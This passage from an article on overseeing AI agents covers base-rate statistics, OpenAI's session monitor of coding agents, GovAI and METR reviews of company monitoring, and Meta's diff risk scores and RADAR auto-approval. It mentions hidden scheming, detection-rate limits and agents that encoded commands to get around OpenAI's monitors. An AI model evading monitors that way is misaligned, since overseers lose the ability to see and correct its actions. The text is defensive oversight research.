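For the third step, suppose 10 of 200 held-out runs failed. Forecasting a 5% risk for every run gives an average squared error of 0.0475. A similarity rule gives 40 of the runs a 20% risk, and 8 of those failed. It gives the other 160 a 1.25% risk, and 2 of those failed. Its error is 0.042, which is better than forecasting the overall rate. If the rule had given the first group a 40% risk, it would have ranked the runs in the same order, but its error would have been 0.050, which is worse than forecasting 5% for every run.

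This comparison includes only 10 failures, and the rule's advantage would have disappeared if three of the eight in the first group had happened in the second group instead. An overseer with so few failures to learn from should keep testing the rule on new runs before letting it approve anything, and repeat the test whenever the agent, its tools or its permissions change. The overseer should also check whether the rule improves on the merits review, since similar runs may only confirm what a reviewer can already see in the plan.

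A nearest-neighbour search returns past runs even when none are close to the plan, so the monitor needs a separate check that enough of them are similar. The system that Maggi and colleagues built uses 30 cases even if few of them are close. For an unfamiliar plan, the monitor should instead report something like "2 runs above the minimum similarity, too few for an estimate; overall failure rate 5%". The overseer then knows that the decision has to rest on the review of the plan's merits.

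## Evidence from monitoring in use

Most of the studies so far used stored runs or staged tasks. Organisations that monitor agents every day can provide evidence from ordinary work, where harm is rare and nobody knows in advance which runs will go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of monitors that judge each run by its content. Meta also uses the record of past software changes to decide which new ones need a closer look.

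### What OpenAI's alert counts can show

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. After an agent acts, a language model reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and rates the severity of any misbehaviour. As described, the model assesses each finished run on its merits, without using similar past sessions.

According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

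An organisation planning something similar at this scale could use these counts as a base rate for alerts and expect about seven moderate ones a day, which a small team could investigate. The counts don't measure how often harm occurred, because an alert shows only that the monitor flagged something. They also include alerts from the deliberate tests and omit any misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

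The 3/n rule for harmless runs also applies to the absence of top-level alerts. If the total was 30 million independent runs, the rule puts the rate of such alerts below one in 10 million. But the upper bound on the rate of actual scheming depends on how much of it the monitor would detect:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (number of runs × detection rate)

The bound is one in 5 million if the detection rate is 50%, and one in 100,000 if it is 1%. If agents could hide their scheming completely, the absence of alerts would be no evidence against scheming.

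OpenAI's main evidence about detection is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others. But employees may notice only the obvious cases. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR later found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested the system.

### What outsiders could check

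*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines monitoring that takes place after an agent has acted. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things a misaligned agent might do. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring, and it concludes that outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's system works.

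Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a person. The share of attacks that lead to a response could be much lower than the share flagged. For example, if a monitor flags 90% of attacks, an automatic filter passes 70% of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, only about 50% of the attacks would lead to a response.

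GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of agent activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Companies should also make the attacks resemble real ones. These figures would help outsiders estimate the detection rate required for the OpenAI calculation, though the estimate's accuracy would depend on how realistic the synthetic attacks are.

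Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

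The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its description of the monitoring but could not test the monitors. Anthropic also had the right to redact or block their review, although it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

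Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies an outside view to whole models rather than to agents' plans. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. A reference class of models is very small. Even if a company had examined ten earlier models and correctly found that none had the problem, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be 26%. The company would also have to show that its tests would have found the problem in those models. The report's conclusion also rests on several other arguments.

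### Scoring software changes by past incidents

Meta's *Diff Risk Score* is much closer to the outside view. It estimates how likely a proposed change to Meta's code, which Meta calls a "diff", is to cause an incident that affects users.

Meta developed its risk models to replace code freezes. During busy periods such as the winter holidays, the company used to stop engineers from changing important parts of the code. Later, it asked experts to name the riskiest folders and restricted only changes to those. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested the folder rule on past changes. It would have flagged 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused incidents.

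They then built two statistical models from past outcomes. One scores each file by facts such as its length, how often engineers have changed it, and whether a change to it has ever caused an incident. The other scores the whole change and adds facts such as how many files it affects. When they set each model to flag 27.3% of changes, the file model caught 56% of the changes that caused incidents and the change model caught 60.8%.

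Past incidents were the most useful input in both models. In the file model, knowing whether an earlier change to the file had caused an incident improved the fit about four times as much as the next best fact, whether the file belonged to a core service. The ratio was about five in the change model. By contrast, SENTRY's retrieval score ranked only fourth among its inputs. However, the researchers don't report how many incidents the models would catch without this input, and related facts might partly make up for its absence.

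Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, added language models that read the change itself. They trained on about 855,000 past changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents, and tested on later ones. The table gives the share of incidents caught when Meta flags the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes:

| Evidence used | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
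| Facts about the change, its files and its author | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Text of the change, with only a small added classifier trained on outcomes | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Text of the change, with the language model itself trained on outcomes | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Reading the change helped the language model only after it had been trained on past outcomes. That training also carried over to a different part of the company, where the 10% of changes the model rated riskiest included 39.4% of incidents, compared with 26.3% for the statistical model already in use there. This favours training a monitor on past outcomes over having it read a few retrieved cases, although the researchers did not test retrieval.

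Even the best model's flags were nearly all false alarms. The test data contained 305 incidents and about 181,000 changes, so flagging the riskiest 5% meant flagging about 9,050. About 80 of those, or one in 113, caused incidents. If a closer look at each flagged change costs $100 and always prevents the incident, it is worthwhile only if an incident costs more than about $11,300. An outage at Meta would easily cost more than that, but a rollback at the online shop costs only $4,000.

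### The effect on releases

Meta used the file model during three days of record traffic in July 2023. The model flagged 26% of changes, and the company had no major incidents. The change model then flagged 16% of changes during the winter freeze. Engineers could still release a flagged change if they gave an acceptable reason. Mockus and colleagues report 42% more released changes and 52% fewer incidents than in the previous winter, so incidents per change fell by about two thirds.

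The company has since expanded its use of the score. Meta (2025) says that during a major event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that an earlier freeze would have blocked, and that these had "minimal production impact". It also reports 19 uses for its risk tools.

These results show that Meta could relax its freezes without an obvious increase in incidents, but not how much of the improvement came from the score. Meta may also have improved its tests, changed its products or had better luck between the two winters, and there was no similar group of engineers working without the score. Some incidents may only have been delayed, because an engineer who can't release a risky change in December may release it in January. A fair comparison would also count the incidents in the weeks after each freeze.

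### A track record for each kind of agent task

Meta now applies the same approach to changes written by AI agents. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that can release some changes without human review. Many of these changes come from *runbooks*, prepared prompts that tell an agent how to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A change from a runbook has to pass five checks:

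1. *Past outcomes.* Over the previous 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no incidents. Engineers must have reversed few of them and rejected few in review, and the runbook must have produced a minimum number of released changes.
2. *Fixed rules.* The system excludes some sensitive code, including code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
3. *Risk score.* The change must be among the safest 20% by Diff Risk Score, or the safest 50% if Meta has put the runbook on a list of those with strong safety records.
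4. *Merits review.* A language model reads the change. It must find no signs of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
5. *Delay.* The system waits before releasing the change, so a person can still reject it.

RADAR is the closest working example of this design. It combines the outcomes of past agent runs with a review of each change's merits and applies a fixed rule for approval. The reference class is easy to define because every change from a runbook began with the same instructions. If two runbooks make identical changes but engineers have often had to reverse one runbook's work, RADAR blocks that runbook and lets the other continue.

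About 0.17% of changes caused incidents in the data that Abreu and colleagues used. By the 3/n rule, a runbook would need roughly 1,800 changes without an incident before Meta could be 95% confident that its incident rate was no higher than 0.17%. Reversals are probably more common than incidents, so Meta can detect a bad runbook sooner by tracking them.

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000, including some written by people or by fixed scripts. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Their median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

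RADAR handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe. In the 2024 test, the half of changes scored safest contained only 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth of the rate in the other half. Selection by the score alone could therefore account for much of the difference in incident rates between RADAR changes and others, even if RADAR's review caught nothing. Adams and colleagues say their estimate is not causal, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

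Meta could measure the effect of the runbook's record in the same way the shop could test its refused column drops. It would take a random sample of the changes that only this check blocks, run them on copies of its systems, and count the failures. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the record catches problems that the risk score and the language model would miss.

### Why a comparison group matters

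Comparisons within a log can also mislead. In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, and so were changes to more thoroughly tested code. Mockus and colleagues explain that engineers often sense which changes are dangerous and check them more carefully, but can't catch every fault. An overseer who saw that reviewed plans had ended badly more often might wrongly conclude that human review was doing harm, and reduce it.

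Random assignment avoids this problem. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 code changes from the riskiest 5%. For some changes, the system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. If the change's author tried to release it without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one, a warning appeared, which the author could bypass by giving a reason.

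The extra review led to a 9.56% increase in the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold, while total processing time rose by only 0.45%. Reviewers wrote more comments, and authors made more revisions and abandoned more changes. This is good evidence that a score learned from past outcomes can direct human attention without slowing people down much.

However, the trial measured risk by the same score used to select the changes. An author might lower the score without making the change safer, for example by splitting the change into smaller parts. The trial also tested the extra review and the warning together, and did not test whether using the score was a better way to choose which changes to examine than reviewing them on their merits.

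Measuring actual incidents would take a much larger trial. If 0.9% of the riskiest changes cause incidents, as in the 2024 data, each half of a 15,000-change trial would have about 66 incidents. Meta would need about 170,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in incidents. Most organisations would have to measure a more common outcome, such as rollbacks, and check separately that it predicts serious harm.

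### What a usable record needs

Meta's models depend on unusually good outcome labels. After an incident, engineers have to identify and record its trigger, including a link to the software change if one was responsible. Most researchers have to guess which earlier change caused a fault, and Mockus and colleagues warn that these guesses can be very inaccurate. Even at Meta, the cause can be unclear when engineers release several changes close together, and people sometimes fix a problem without reporting an incident.

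Problems that appear late can make a base rate too low. Suppose 6 of the shop's 40 column drops will eventually need a rollback, but for half of those 6 the problem appears only when the accounts team closes the month. A week after the last drop, the log might show 3 rollbacks, a rate of 7.5% instead of 15%. Giving more weight to recent runs would make this worse, because their outcomes are the least complete. The shop could leave a run out of its base rates until the next month-end has passed, or estimate how many problems usually appear after that point.

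The agent must not be able to change the log of its actions. An agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete the log, so a separate system should write it, using credentials that the agent can't reach. The log should record what each command did as well as its text. OpenAI found agents that encoded commands in ways that got around its monitors, and such a command may look harmless in a text search even if its effects are obvious.

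Keeping logs longer gives an overseer more past runs to compare a plan with, but the logs may contain customers' details, passwords or employees' conversations. European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. But the EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically, and their suppliers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

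The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so organisations need to check which date applies to their systems. An agent that maintains a shop's database would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, a log that meets the minimum may not be enough to calculate a base rate, because the Act requires a record of events but not a label for how each run eventually turned out.

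The shop could delete the full text of old runs and keep a short entry for each one, with the type of action, the permissions, whether the action was reversible, the agent's version and the eventual outcome. It could calculate most base rates from these entries, but it would need the full text to show a monitor the whole case or to compute new embeddings. It would therefore have to decide which runs to keep in full before deleting the rest.
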